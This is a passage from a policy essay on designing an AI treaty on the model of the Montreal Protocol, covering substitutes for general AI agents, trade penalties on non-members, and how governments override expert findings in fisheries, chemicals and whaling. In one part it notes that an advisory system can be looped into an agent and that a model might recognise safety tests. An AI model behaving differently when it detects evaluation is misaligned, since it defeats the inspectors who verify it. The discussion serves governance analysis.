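This history can discourage producers from investing in substitutes. If the company in the example expects governments to ban its substitute after two years on the market, the substitute would bring in 12 instead of 30, which doesn't cover the 20 needed to develop it. DuPont made the same argument in 1990, when it told Congress that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment. The argument was reasonable, although DuPont was also defending a product it hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. A panel can reduce the conflict by checking proposed substitutes for harms outside the treaty's subject before companies build factories. If the best available substitute is only a temporary improvement, governments can announce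 its end date at the start, so companies know how long they have to recover their costs.

### What might replace the most dangerous AI

For AI, the restricted product would presumably be a highly capable general system that can pursue goals on its own. Several substitutes have been proposed, but none has been through anything like the CFC transition.

Narrow tools do one kind of work. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and has been very useful to biologists, but it can't plan a cyberattack or run a company. A treaty could restrict general systems and still allow tools like this.

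Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" that would understand a great deal but would not act or have goals of its own. One part would build theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. They suggested using it for scientific research, for work on safer AI, and as a guardrail that blocks another system's actions when they seem too likely to cause harm.

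Developers could also keep building general agents but provide much stronger evidence that they are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes pairing a system with a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a proof or calculation showing that the system's behaviour will meet that standard.

These proposals meet the existing demand to very different degrees. A narrow tool may satisfy a drug company that wants protein structures, but many customers buy general agents because they want finished work. Suppose a programming job has 30 steps. If an agent does them all, a person spends 20 minutes checking the result. If a system only advises, the person spends five minutes carrying out each step, or two and a half hours in total. Even if the advice is just as good, the customer pays for more than seven times as much human labour. Gwern Branwen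 argued more generally in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that can act tend to beat systems that only advise, so people will keep turning advisory systems into agents. Agents with strong safety assurance would meet almost all of the demand, if anyone can build them.

DuPont changed sides partly because it expected to dominate the new market. Today's leading AI developers would have no such advantage in many narrow tools, where a company with good medical or engineering data might do better. Scientist AI is being developed mainly at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. If LawZero succeeds, current developers could still lose their most valuable product, so its success alone wouldn't lead them to support a limit. They could sell the guardrail version more easily, but customers buy a guardrail along with an agent, so it adds to the market for agents instead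 of replacing it.

Safety assurance suits the current large developers best because it would be expensive, and small competitors might not be able to afford it, much as small chemical producers could not compete in HFCs. The large companies therefore have a reason to support a strict rule, but also to define "assured" as whatever they already do, so an independent panel would have to set the standard.

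Any company considering these investments would face the same choice as in the ten-year example, but with less time to recover its costs. A leading AI model may stay competitive for only a few months, while a new kind of AI could take years to develop. The company would have to believe that a restriction would last through several generations of models, and current law provides little reason to believe that.

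### Telling the substitute from the original

A laboratory can easily distinguish an HFC from a CFC in a gas sample. If customs officers had been unable to tell them apart, producers could have relabelled CFCs and sold them as HFCs.

Narrow AI tools come closest to passing this test. An inspector with access to the training data could confirm that a model had learned only from protein sequences, and could check that it fails at everything else. The test is much harder to pass if the tool is a general language model that the developer has trained to discuss only proteins. The model probably still has its general abilities, and someone with the weights might recover them.

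Scientist AI poses a different problem because a system that only answers questions can easily be made to act. A user could write a short program that asks the model which action would best achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The model would be unchanged from the one an inspector approved, but combined with the program it would behave much like an agent. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people use the system, perhaps by allowing access only through a monitored service. Strong safety assurance is even harder to check from outside, because safe and unsafe agents may behave identically in ordinary use. A rival state would need to examine the proof and its assumptions, or rely on tests that the model might recognise.

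The candidate substitutes that are easiest to recognise meet the least of the demand, and the one that meets the most is the hardest to verify. This may not be a coincidence, since a substitute that did everything the dangerous product does would resemble it.

A panel could still copy TEAP's method and assess uses one at a time. For drug discovery, customer service or software testing, it could ask whether a narrow or advisory system is good enough, and recommend a temporary exemption if it isn't. Exemptions would be riskier than they were for CFCs, though. The twenty grams of propellant in an inhaler have few other uses, but a general agent exempted for defending computer networks could also attack them. An exemption for AI would have to specify the operator, place and level of access as well as the purpose.

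### The demand for an advantage over rivals

Even a perfect commercial substitute might not satisfy governments. Someone who buys a refrigerator wants cold food and doesn't mind if the neighbours have it too, but a government seeking strategic advantage wants to be ahead of its rival, and no product can put both ahead. A safer AI that gave one state a decisive lead would threaten the other nearly as much as the original would, and one that gave neither a lead would not meet the demand. Militaries also value a general system because it may be able to do things nobody has thought of yet, and a set of narrow tools can't be relied on for that. These objections seem largely sound, and better engineering would not remove them.

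Governments may want an advantage mainly because they are afraid of falling behind. A limit that both sides can verify would ease that fear without giving either a lead. States have given up whole categories of weapon before, as in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States still had nuclear weapons, arguably a substitute for biological ones, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme after signing. The convention had no inspections, so neither side could check whether the other was complying.

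An advanced AI system gives a state an advantage only if the state can control it. Suppose a government values a successful system at 10 and puts the damage from losing control at 100. If *q* is the probability of losing control, building the system is worthwhile only when 10(1 − *q*) is greater than 100*q*, or when *q* is below about 9 per cent. An assessment body that convincingly put the risk at 20 per cent would remove the reason to build the system, even without a substitute, but if it put the risk at 2 per cent, the government would go ahead. Much of the disagreement about strategic advantage is therefore about *q*, although a government that believes its rival will build the system anyway may accept a higher risk.

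Substitutes can also separate commercial demand from military demand. The US military's insistence on CFC solvents looked like a serious obstacle in 1987, but the military needed clean circuit boards, which other methods could supply. Safer systems may likewise be able to provide some of what governments now want from general AI, such as better translation, faster logistics and more secure software. If so, and if those systems also satisfy hospitals, banks and software companies, a government that still wants the dangerous system for the lead it gives over a rival will have far fewer companies lobbying on its side.

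## Making it costly to stay outside

Substitutes make it easier to comply with a finding, but they rarely remove the whole burden, and a government unwilling to bear the rest can leave the treaty or never join. If leaving carries no penalty, making findings more binding makes this problem worse. A government doesn't need to leave over a report it can ignore, but it has a much stronger reason to leave the Montreal Protocol, where the other parties can tighten the treaty's limits even when it votes against the change.

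States that leave also undo some of the work of those that stay. If members close factories that made 100 tonnes of a chemical, and a country outside the treaty opens factories that make 80, world production falls by only 20 tonnes, while the members lose all the jobs at the factories they closed. The next government to face an expensive finding will see that the business went to a country outside the treaty, and will have a reason to leave too.

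### How the ozone treaty treated outsiders

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. The 1987 text, on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* page, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within one year of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, so the ban began on 1 January 1990.

The original rule on exports was milder. From 1993 a developed country could still sell to a non-party, but under the accounting rules in the UNEP handbook it could no longer subtract the sale from its own consumption. A country that made 1,000 tonnes and exported 200 would have consumed 800 tonnes if the buyer was a party, but 1,000 if the buyer was a non-party. An amendment later replaced this rule with a complete ban on exports to non-parties from the same date.

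The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing them from non-parties. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Customs officers can't easily tell what a circuit board was cleaned with, and in 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible.

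The current version, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines, from data the country has submitted, that it is keeping to the limits. A state therefore does not lose its trade merely for failing to join. A state also counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 will count as non-parties for HFCs if they haven't ratified when that part of the trade ban starts in 2033.

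### Paying poorer countries to join

Large developing countries could make their own CFCs, so a trade ban alone was a weak threat to them. The treaty allowed a developing country to delay its cuts for ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. China and India had about two billion people between them in 1990. At 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of the CFCs the world made in 1985, and outside the treaty they would have had no limit.

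China and India wanted money before they would join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which uses contributions from developed countries to pay for new equipment, technical advice and training in developing ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries backed the original agreement in 1987. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

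The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and $510 million for 1994 to 1996. Its three-year budgets then stayed between $450 million and $573 million through 2023, so inflation steadily reduced their value. The budget jumped to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, as countries began to cut HFCs.

In November 2026 it fell again. TEAP had slightly lowered its estimate of the need for 2027 to 2029, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The total is 57 per cent of TEAP's lowest figure. The Secretariat calls the support adequate, and it may be if the donors were right that many countries already consume far less than their baselines.

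Underfunding also carries a legal risk for donors, because it weakens their claim that everyone else must comply. Under Article 5, a developing country can notify the other parties that it can't meet its obligations because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter.

### Barrett's argument with ten states

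Trade bans can keep a treaty together without anyone using them. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation, provided the treaty also has a minimum membership.

In a simple example, ten states can each restrict a dangerous product. A state that does so loses 4, but its restriction spares every state, including itself, harm worth 1. If all ten restrict, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. But a state gets back only 1 of the 4 it loses by restricting, so it is better off by 3 if it stays out, whatever the others do. No state will therefore join unless there is a penalty for staying out.

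Members now ban trade with outsiders, and each member's ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 1. An outsider facing *m* members gains *m* in avoided harm and loses *m* in trade, for a payoff of 0. If it joins, its payoff is *m* + 1 − 4, or *m* − 3.

| Other states that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out, no bans | Result of staying out, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
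| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

A state gains by joining once more than three others have joined, so there are two stable outcomes. If no state has joined, one that joins alone loses 3, so no state joins. If every state has joined, one that leaves falls from 6 to 0, so all of them stay and no one has to impose a ban.

A minimum membership, unlike the bans, helps states get from the first outcome to the second. If the treaty takes effect only when five states have ratified it, a government risks nothing by ratifying early, because it has no obligations until there are five members, and at that point it already gains 1. The Montreal Protocol had a clause of this kind, which required 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 16*).

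The penalty also has to be large enough to keep states from leaving. In the example, a state that leaves a full treaty saves 3 points and faces nine bans, so each ban must reduce its payoff by more than a third of a point. Otherwise the treaty will collapse even after every state has joined.

### When bans hurt the members too

So far the bans have not hurt the members that impose them, which is unrealistic because trade usually benefits both sides. Suppose a member also loses half a point for each ban it imposes. A state that joins then loses 0.5 for every state still outside, so joining benefits it only after more than five others have joined. If the member loses a full point per ban, perhaps because outsiders retaliate, more than six others must have joined. The minimum membership therefore has to rise from five to seven in the first case and to eight in the second.

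Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, prove more generally that when outsiders can retaliate in kind, a state gains from joining only once more than half of the other states have joined. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore see staying out as safer.

They also ran an experiment with students in groups of five. A group could keep trade separate from contributions to a common good, so that everyone had free trade whether or not they contributed. Or it could link the two, so that contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on the whole group. In another, the link took effect only if it had enough votes that contributing would be worthwhile, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute.

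When trade was worth relatively little, all 20 groups in the single-vote version tried the link, but fewer than half succeeded with it. In the version with a minimum, only 8 of 20 groups adopted the link at the first vote, but three-quarters eventually tried it, and nearly all members of those groups contributed. Failure was hard to reverse in the single-vote versions, where 15 of 18 failures led to another failure or to the group abandoning the link.

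Another test required the same majority, but people who had voted for the link could still choose whether to contribute. It did no better than the single vote. This suggests that a show of support is not enough and that the states that bring a treaty into force have to be bound by it.

If bans are expensive for members, outsiders may also doubt that members will impose them. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The ozone bans were more credible because some producers in member countries expected to profit from the substitutes.

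It is harder to say how much the ozone bans achieved. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that the trade restrictions led some countries to join because others had. But *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the treaty's benefits exceeded its costs for most countries, and that some influential states had reason to act alone. Those states were never in the position of Barrett's ten. The bans probably mattered most to countries that cared less about the ozone layer but wanted to export refrigerators, and the fund mattered most to China and India.

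### What members could withhold from an AI outsider

An AI treaty could use access to chips, cloud services and markets in the same way. Chips look like the strongest option, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, without any treaty. A country already cut off from chips loses no further access to them by staying outside. To give it a reason to join, members would have to offer to resume sales, which is a real concession to a rival. A long ban also gives the outsider a reason to build its own chip industry, so the threat weakens each year.

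Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres. They can end a customer's access quickly and can see roughly how much the customer uses. Cutting off access would work against a company or a small state, but not against a country with large data centres of its own.

Members could also bar outsiders' AI models from their markets, as the EU can already do with models that break its AI Act. This would put pressure on companies that depend on foreign customers, but not on military programmes. It would also have little effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. If members tried to ban goods made with forbidden AI, such as new drugs or software, they would face the circuit-board problem again, because a product need not show any sign of how it was designed.

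### Two dominant states

A model with ten equal states fits AI poorly. The UN's AI panel, which the United States had opposed, reported in July 2026 that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent (*UN's first global AI science panel*, The Next Web, 2026). All other countries share the remaining tenth.

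These figures show that the ozone treaty's rule on entry into force would not work for AI. The United States alone has enough computing power to meet a two-thirds threshold, so the treaty could take effect once it and ten small states had joined, leaving China unbound. No American government would sign such a treaty. If the threshold were more than 85 per cent of computing power, the treaty could not take effect without both countries. Either could then block it, but neither would be bound without the other.

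The two governments also care about their relative positions, which changes what a penalty has to do. Suppose there are two states, A and B. Holding back costs a state 4 and spares each of them harm worth 3. If both hold back, each gains 2. If only A does, A loses 1 and B gains 3. If A then cuts off trade, how much must B lose before it prefers to join?

If B cares only about its own result, any loss above 1 is enough. If B also subtracts a fraction *k* of A's gain from its own, the loss has to be larger:

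| Weight B puts on A's gain (*k*) | Loss needed if only B suffers | Loss needed if A suffers equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 1 | More than 1 |
| ½ | More than 2.5 | More than 5 |
| 1 | More than 4 | No loss is enough |

In the last entry, *k* is 1, so B cares only about the gap between its payoff and A's. B gets a lead of 4 by staying out while A holds back. If a break in trade lowers both payoffs by 10, the lead is still 4. Between rivals, a penalty therefore works only to the extent that it hurts the outsider more than the member.

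A chip ban might pass that test on its own, but China could retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which many manufacturers need, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025 during a tariff dispute with the United States. If one side withheld chips and the other withheld minerals, the result could be close to the right-hand column.

Other countries have little computing power, but some of them are essential to the supply of chips. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all joined, they could in principle make staying out expensive even for the United States. But it is hard to imagine Taiwan doing this when it relies on American support against China.

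### How long a members-only limit would hold

If one of the two stayed out, a limit might gain the members very little time. The best open-weight models, many of them from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, give a rough idea of how far China trails. Epoch AI finds that they have averaged four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses a different index and puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, 3.4 months behind. On that index, the gap has ranged from nearly ten months for a model released in December 2024 to as little as 2.2 months since then.

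Suppose the members froze their best public models where they are and China stayed outside. At their current pace, Chinese developers would catch up in about four months and then pull ahead. Developers that are behind can copy methods and train on a stronger model's answers, but they would soon have nothing new to learn from the frozen models, so their progress might slow. Catching up would take eight months at half the current pace and 16 months at a quarter of it. Even 16 months is only a few months longer than an ozone-style adjustment normally takes to go from proposal to legal force. These estimates cover only public models, so the lag behind what the leading companies have built but not released may be longer.

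A limit that included both the United States and China could hold much longer. Developers elsewhere would have far fewer chips and no new American or Chinese models to build on. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an outsider with a fiftieth of the computing power needed to train a forbidden model today could train one in about three and a half years. A chip ban would lengthen that time by restricting the outsider's computing power. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so any limit would have to start above the level of existing open models.

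### Trade law, retaliation and poorer states

Trade law is probably the weakest objection. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid governments to discriminate between goods from different members, with exceptions for health and national security. Barrett and Dannenberg call the organisation's position on linking trade to other agreements ambiguous, but they read its past rulings as favouring multilateral efforts over unilateral ones. An AI treaty could strengthen its case by copying the ozone treaty's rule, which exempts from trade restrictions any outsider that can prove it keeps to the limits.

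Retaliation is a more serious problem. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, and assumed all countries would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reject that assumption because a country facing tariffs does better by retaliating. If linking trade to an agreement fails, countries can end up with neither the restriction nor the trade they had before. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (2024), Barrett joined others in calling for narrow, binding agreements modeled on the Montreal Protocol. For AI, this could mean trade bans on only advanced chips and the services that run on them. A narrow ban does less damage if it fails, but also puts less pressure on a country that can make its own chips.

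There is also a strong objection on behalf of poorer states. The UN panel warned that they risk being locked out of AI, unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. They contribute almost nothing to the danger, and it would be hard to defend a ban that cut off a hospital's cloud services because its government had not ratified a treaty.

The ozone treaty gave such countries money and a ten-year delay. A delay would be dangerous for AI, because a company could avoid the limit by moving its data centre to a country that didn't yet have to enforce it. It would be safer to exempt countries whose data centres together hold fewer than about 2,900 of the chips in the earlier example, the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A fund could then pay for access to permitted models and for training local inspectors to check the systems their hospitals and ministries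 buy from abroad.

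## How governments set findings aside, and how to tell

A government can avoid acting on a finding that would be expensive to follow without breaking the treaty's rules. It can persuade other members to accept a weaker limit, ask for an exemption, block the decision, lodge an objection, or decline to acknowledge the report. Each of these is an override, a decision that departs from a finding the decision body asked for. An override can be justified, because governments answer for jobs and prices that they may not have asked the experts to consider. Some overrides happen in a public vote, while others leave an official record in which the government appears to have followed the finding.

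### Setting a looser number

Every December, the EU's fisheries ministers meet behind closed doors for about three days to decide how much their fleets may catch the following year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends a maximum catch for each stock, but the ministers can set a higher one.

The simplest measure of an override is the adopted limit divided by the advised limit. If ICES advises 4,900 tonnes and ministers adopt 10,000, the ratio is 2.04, and the excess is 5,100 tonnes. Combining many stocks is harder, as four invented ones show:

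| Stock | Advised (tonnes) | Adopted (tonnes) | Ratio | Excess (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herring | 100,000 | 105,000 | 1.05 | 5,000 |
| Sole | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| Haddock | 20,000 | 18,000 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cod | 0 | 500 | None | 500 |

Ministers exceeded the advice for three of the four stocks, or 75 per cent. The average of the three ratios is 1.32, which suggests an excess of 32 per cent, but most of that comes from the tiny sole fishery. Total excess divided by total advice is 6,500 / 121,000, or about 5 per cent. Critics would therefore quote the 75 per cent figure, while the ministers' press office would quote the 5 per cent figure.

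Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, used the last method for EU limits from 2001 to 2015. It works even when the advice is zero, for which no ratio can be calculated and which earlier studies had arbitrarily scored as a 100 per cent excess. They also counted a limit below the advice as zero excess, because a low limit for haddock does not offset overfishing of cod. They could compare roughly 1,500 decisions with advice. Ministers exceeded the advice by an average of 20 per cent a year. The excess fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015, but about seven limits in ten were above the advice throughout the period.

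Spain and Portugal gained the most from this, with catch limits 37 per cent above scientific advice. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

Ministers sometimes have a defence. Boats that fish for haddock also catch cod, so a cod limit of zero could keep the haddock fleet in port. The figures for single stocks are also rough, because ICES and the EU divide the sea differently. Carpenter and colleagues asked the European Commission how it matched advice to fishing areas, got no explanation, and had to assume an equal split.

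*Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (Gilmour and Bell, 2026), a report for the British government, covers 79 limits that Britain negotiates, mostly with the EU. For 2026, 31 of them (39 per cent) followed ICES advice, down from 36 in each of the previous two years. Another 46 did not, and two could not be scored. The European Commission (2025) gives a much higher figure, 81 per cent, for stocks that the EU manages alone in the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark and Sweden. When two governments share a stock, each has reason to fear that the other will catch whatever it gives up.

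The British test is also stricter. A limit that matches the advice can still fail if boats have repeatedly caught more than ICES advised. Seven limits that passed for 2025 failed for 2026, and only one, for megrim (a flatfish), failed because it was set too high. Three, all for ling, failed because of past catches. The other three failed because negotiators added clauses that let boats take part of one area's quota in another. In the western Channel, for example, boats may take 3 per cent of the sole quota, about 36 tonnes, in a neighbouring area whose own limit already equals the advice.

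A catch limit can match the scientific advice on paper and still allow more fishing than advised. For pollack, ICES advised a total catch of 3,310 tonnes for 2026, including fish caught by anglers. Negotiators set aside 993 tonnes for anglers and gave the remaining 2,317 to commercial boats. But anglers had recently been catching about 1,559 tonnes a year, so unless new controls on angling work, the total will be about 3,876 tonnes, or 1.17 times the advised catch. This is much harder to spot than the 2006 bluefin tuna quota, which was nearly twice the scientists' figure. The adopted figure used to calculate the ratio should therefore include everything the rules are likely to allow, including any excess that results from side clauses or optimistic deductions.

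### Widening the exemptions

A government can also accept a strict limit and then exempt the uses it cares about. In 1997, the Montreal Protocol's parties agreed that developed countries would stop using the fumigant methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical" uses. Strawberry growers would not have qualified under the essential-use test that had let inhalers keep using CFCs. Under the critical-use test, a use could qualify if the government requesting the exemption judged that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption". The government also had to show that growers had no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances.

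By 1998, the treaty's methyl bromide committee had reported that alternatives existed for about 95 per cent of uses. It then had to review each government's nominations for exemptions and recommend quantities. But the exemption's wording weakened the committee's general finding, because a government could concede that an alternative worked in most fields and produce a local study showing that it didn't work in Californian ones. The committee was also divided, with some members thinking there were alternatives for practically everything and others thinking there were none for strawberries.

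The United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline year for cuts under the Montreal Protocol. It asked to use nearly 10,000 tonnes in 2005, mostly on strawberries and tomatoes. That was almost 40 per cent of the 1991 figure, although the treaty's ordinary limit for 2004 had been 30 per cent. The other parties refused in November 2003, and the American delegation warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported the treaty. At a special meeting the following March, the parties approved most of the request but capped new production at 30 per cent of the 1991 level and required growers to take the rest from stockpiles. For 2007 the United States was still allowed more than 5,000 tonnes, compared with about 700 for the EU.

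Critics see this as evidence that the treaty had always depended on commercial interests. CFC producers had substitutes to sell, but methyl bromide producers mostly did not, and American growers feared losing sales to China, which used very little of the chemical on its strawberries. These critics argue that the parties had replaced a test of what society needs with one of what particular growers might lose. Some economists calculated that growers would eventually bear only a fraction of the cost their government claimed.

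In the treaty's defence, the parties kept reviewing the exemptions, and the tonnages fell year after year. The last exemption for Californian strawberries, in 2016, was for about 230 tonnes. The exemption probably helped keep the United States, the largest user, in the treaty, since a flat refusal in 2003 might have driven it out. But the parties could have given it time without letting it judge its own claim of market disruption.

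An exemption has probably become an override when it allows more than the previous year's limit did, or when the applicant decides whether it qualifies. A yearly total that keeps falling is a good sign, but observers should also check what it leaves out. The treaty has never limited methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine, so those tonnes are not counted among the critical uses.

### Using consensus as a veto

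Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a country that exports a listed chemical must respect the importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but listing does not ban the chemical. A committee of government-appointed experts recommends chemicals for the list, but the parties can add one only by consensus.

The committee had found by 2006 that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria. Chrysotile causes lung cancer, and builders in many poorer countries still use it in roofing and pipes. The parties have failed to list it ever since, although the objectors have changed:

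| Conference | Governments reported as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

The 2011 names come from Insurance Journal (2011), and the 2023 names from Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled*, published by a group that campaigns against asbestos. Canada stopped objecting in 2012, after its last mines had closed, but this made no difference. If each of about 160 parties has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is only about 20 per cent (0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20).

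At the latest conference, in Geneva in spring 2025, the parties listed the pesticide carbosulfan and some products containing another pesticide, fenthion. They could not agree on eight other recommendations, including those for chrysotile, mercury, methyl bromide and the pesticide chlorpyrifos. During the same fortnight, parties to the Stockholm Convention, which covers long-lasting pollutants, agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos with some exemptions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that they also listed two complex groups of industrial chemicals. Most governments belong to both treaties, so many of them accepted the phase-out of chlorpyrifos under one treaty while the parties to the other could not agree even to require an importer's consent.

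The Stockholm Convention lets its parties vote if consensus fails. In 2017 some governments proposed a similar rule for the Rotterdam Convention, under which a 75 per cent vote could list a chemical. According to Hazards, a workers' health magazine that campaigns against asbestos, the governments that opposed listing chrysotile also blocked the proposal. The parties will probably try again at their conference in Panama City, tentatively scheduled for 19 to 30 April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

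This kind of override is easy to recognise because the same recommendation comes up at conference after conference, and the decision body neither refutes it nor acts on it. A single blocked decision is weaker evidence, since a government may have a real scientific objection the first time.

### Objecting or leaving

The International Whaling Commission lets a government opt out of a new rule by objecting within a fixed period. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Norway objected. Iceland has a reservation with the same effect, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts whales in its own waters. Together the three countries kill more than 1,000 whales a year commercially, according to WWF's *Whaling*.

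These overrides are public, but loose catch limits are harder to spot, because a limit can come from the approved method and still be looser than the scientists intended. All three countries can say that they use the commission's own scientific formula, but the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on Responsibilities Related to Commercial Whaling Activities* (2024) points out that they apply it with "less conservative" settings. The formula needs a long-term target for population size. The commission chose 72 per cent of the population's size before whaling, while Norway and Japan have used 60 per cent.

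### Being stricter than the scientists

The same commission has also overridden its scientists in the other direction. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) attributes the suspension of commercial whaling to uncertainty about the whale stocks and disagreement over whether whaling was acceptable at all. The wording implied that catches might resume once the science improved.

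The scientific committee spent more than eight years developing a safe way to set catch limits. Its procedure barred hunting of any population below 54 per cent of its original size. The committee backed it unanimously, but at Kyoto in 1993 the commission, where opponents of whaling had a majority, declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* quotes him as saying that the reasons had "nothing to do with science". He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to lifting the ban. A reader replied, in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, that nobody outside the committee had yet established what it claimed its computer simulations showed.

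The commission accepted the procedure the next year but decided not to use it until it also had an inspection scheme. The condition was reasonable because the Soviet Union had secretly killed huge numbers of whales. In 2002 governments were still negotiating over observers, ship tracking, a DNA register of dead whales and who would pay, and they never finished. In 2024 they voted 37 to 12 for a resolution supporting the ban, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that supporters of whaling failed again in October 2026, when a draft resolution that could have led to its return was withdrawn in Hobart.

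Many people think it is wrong to kill whales however many there are, and population estimates can't refute that. A government that votes for the ban for this reason isn't overriding the scientists, who never claimed to settle the moral question. But the 2024 resolution also includes a factual claim, that the ban is necessary for whale populations to "fully recover", whereas the committee's procedure would permit some hunting of stocks that are already plentiful. Governments can be stricter than the advice out of caution or principle, but they should say which of the two is their reason. A useful warning sign, whether governments are stricter or laxer than the advice, is that they add a new condition whenever the experts meet the old one.

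### Refusing to recognise the report

A government doesn't need an exemption or a veto to avoid a finding that has no legal force, but it may still try to stop other governments from endorsing it. In 2015 the parties to the UN climate convention invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC's member governments approved the report's summary in October 2018. That December, at the climate conference in Katowice, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only agree to "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion", which didn't commit any government to its contents.

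The four governments could do this without identifying an error in the report. They had also been able to contest its wording at the IPCC two months earlier. Fighting over the verb without proposing a correction suggests that they objected to what the finding implies. A government gives up little by fighting this way, and anyone who wants to use the report still can.

The United States went further on 7 January 2026, announcing its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. The administration called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* quotes the president's memorandum, which defines withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing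 participation in or funding to those entities".

When the United States left the IPCC, it reduced the panel's funds and weakened the panel's claim to speak for all the major powers, but it did not free itself from any emission limit. It also lost the chance to object to sentences in the panel's reports, which only governments attending an approval session can do. Treaty designers can take some comfort from that loss, but probably not much, because a government that intends to ignore a report may not care how it is worded.

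### Checking whether a panel's findings bind

An outsider can learn a good deal from public documents by asking a few questions:

- What did the experts say before governments negotiated over it? Without a separate record of the advice, nobody can calculate how far the decision departed from it.
- What must the decision body do if it disagrees? A duty to publish reasons by a deadline is much stronger than a duty to "take account" of a report.
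- How large is the ratio of the adopted limit to the advised one, once exemptions and side clauses are included, and how often is it above 1?
- Who decides whether an exemption is justified, and does the exempted total shrink?
- How many governments does it take to block a decision, and how many times has the same finding come back?
- What does a government lose if it objects or leaves?
- Has the panel ever changed the conduct of a government that stood to lose a lot?

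The last question should count most, because a panel can do very well on all the others if it never asks for anything burdensome.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Suppose a fleet may catch 100 tonnes of fish a year, the stock can sustain only 50, and ministers would keep the current limit without advice. One panel expects ministers to reject any cut of more than 10 per cent, so it advises 90, and they adopt 90. A bolder panel advises 50, and after a dispute the ministers adopt 70.

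| | Advised | Adopted | Ratio | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
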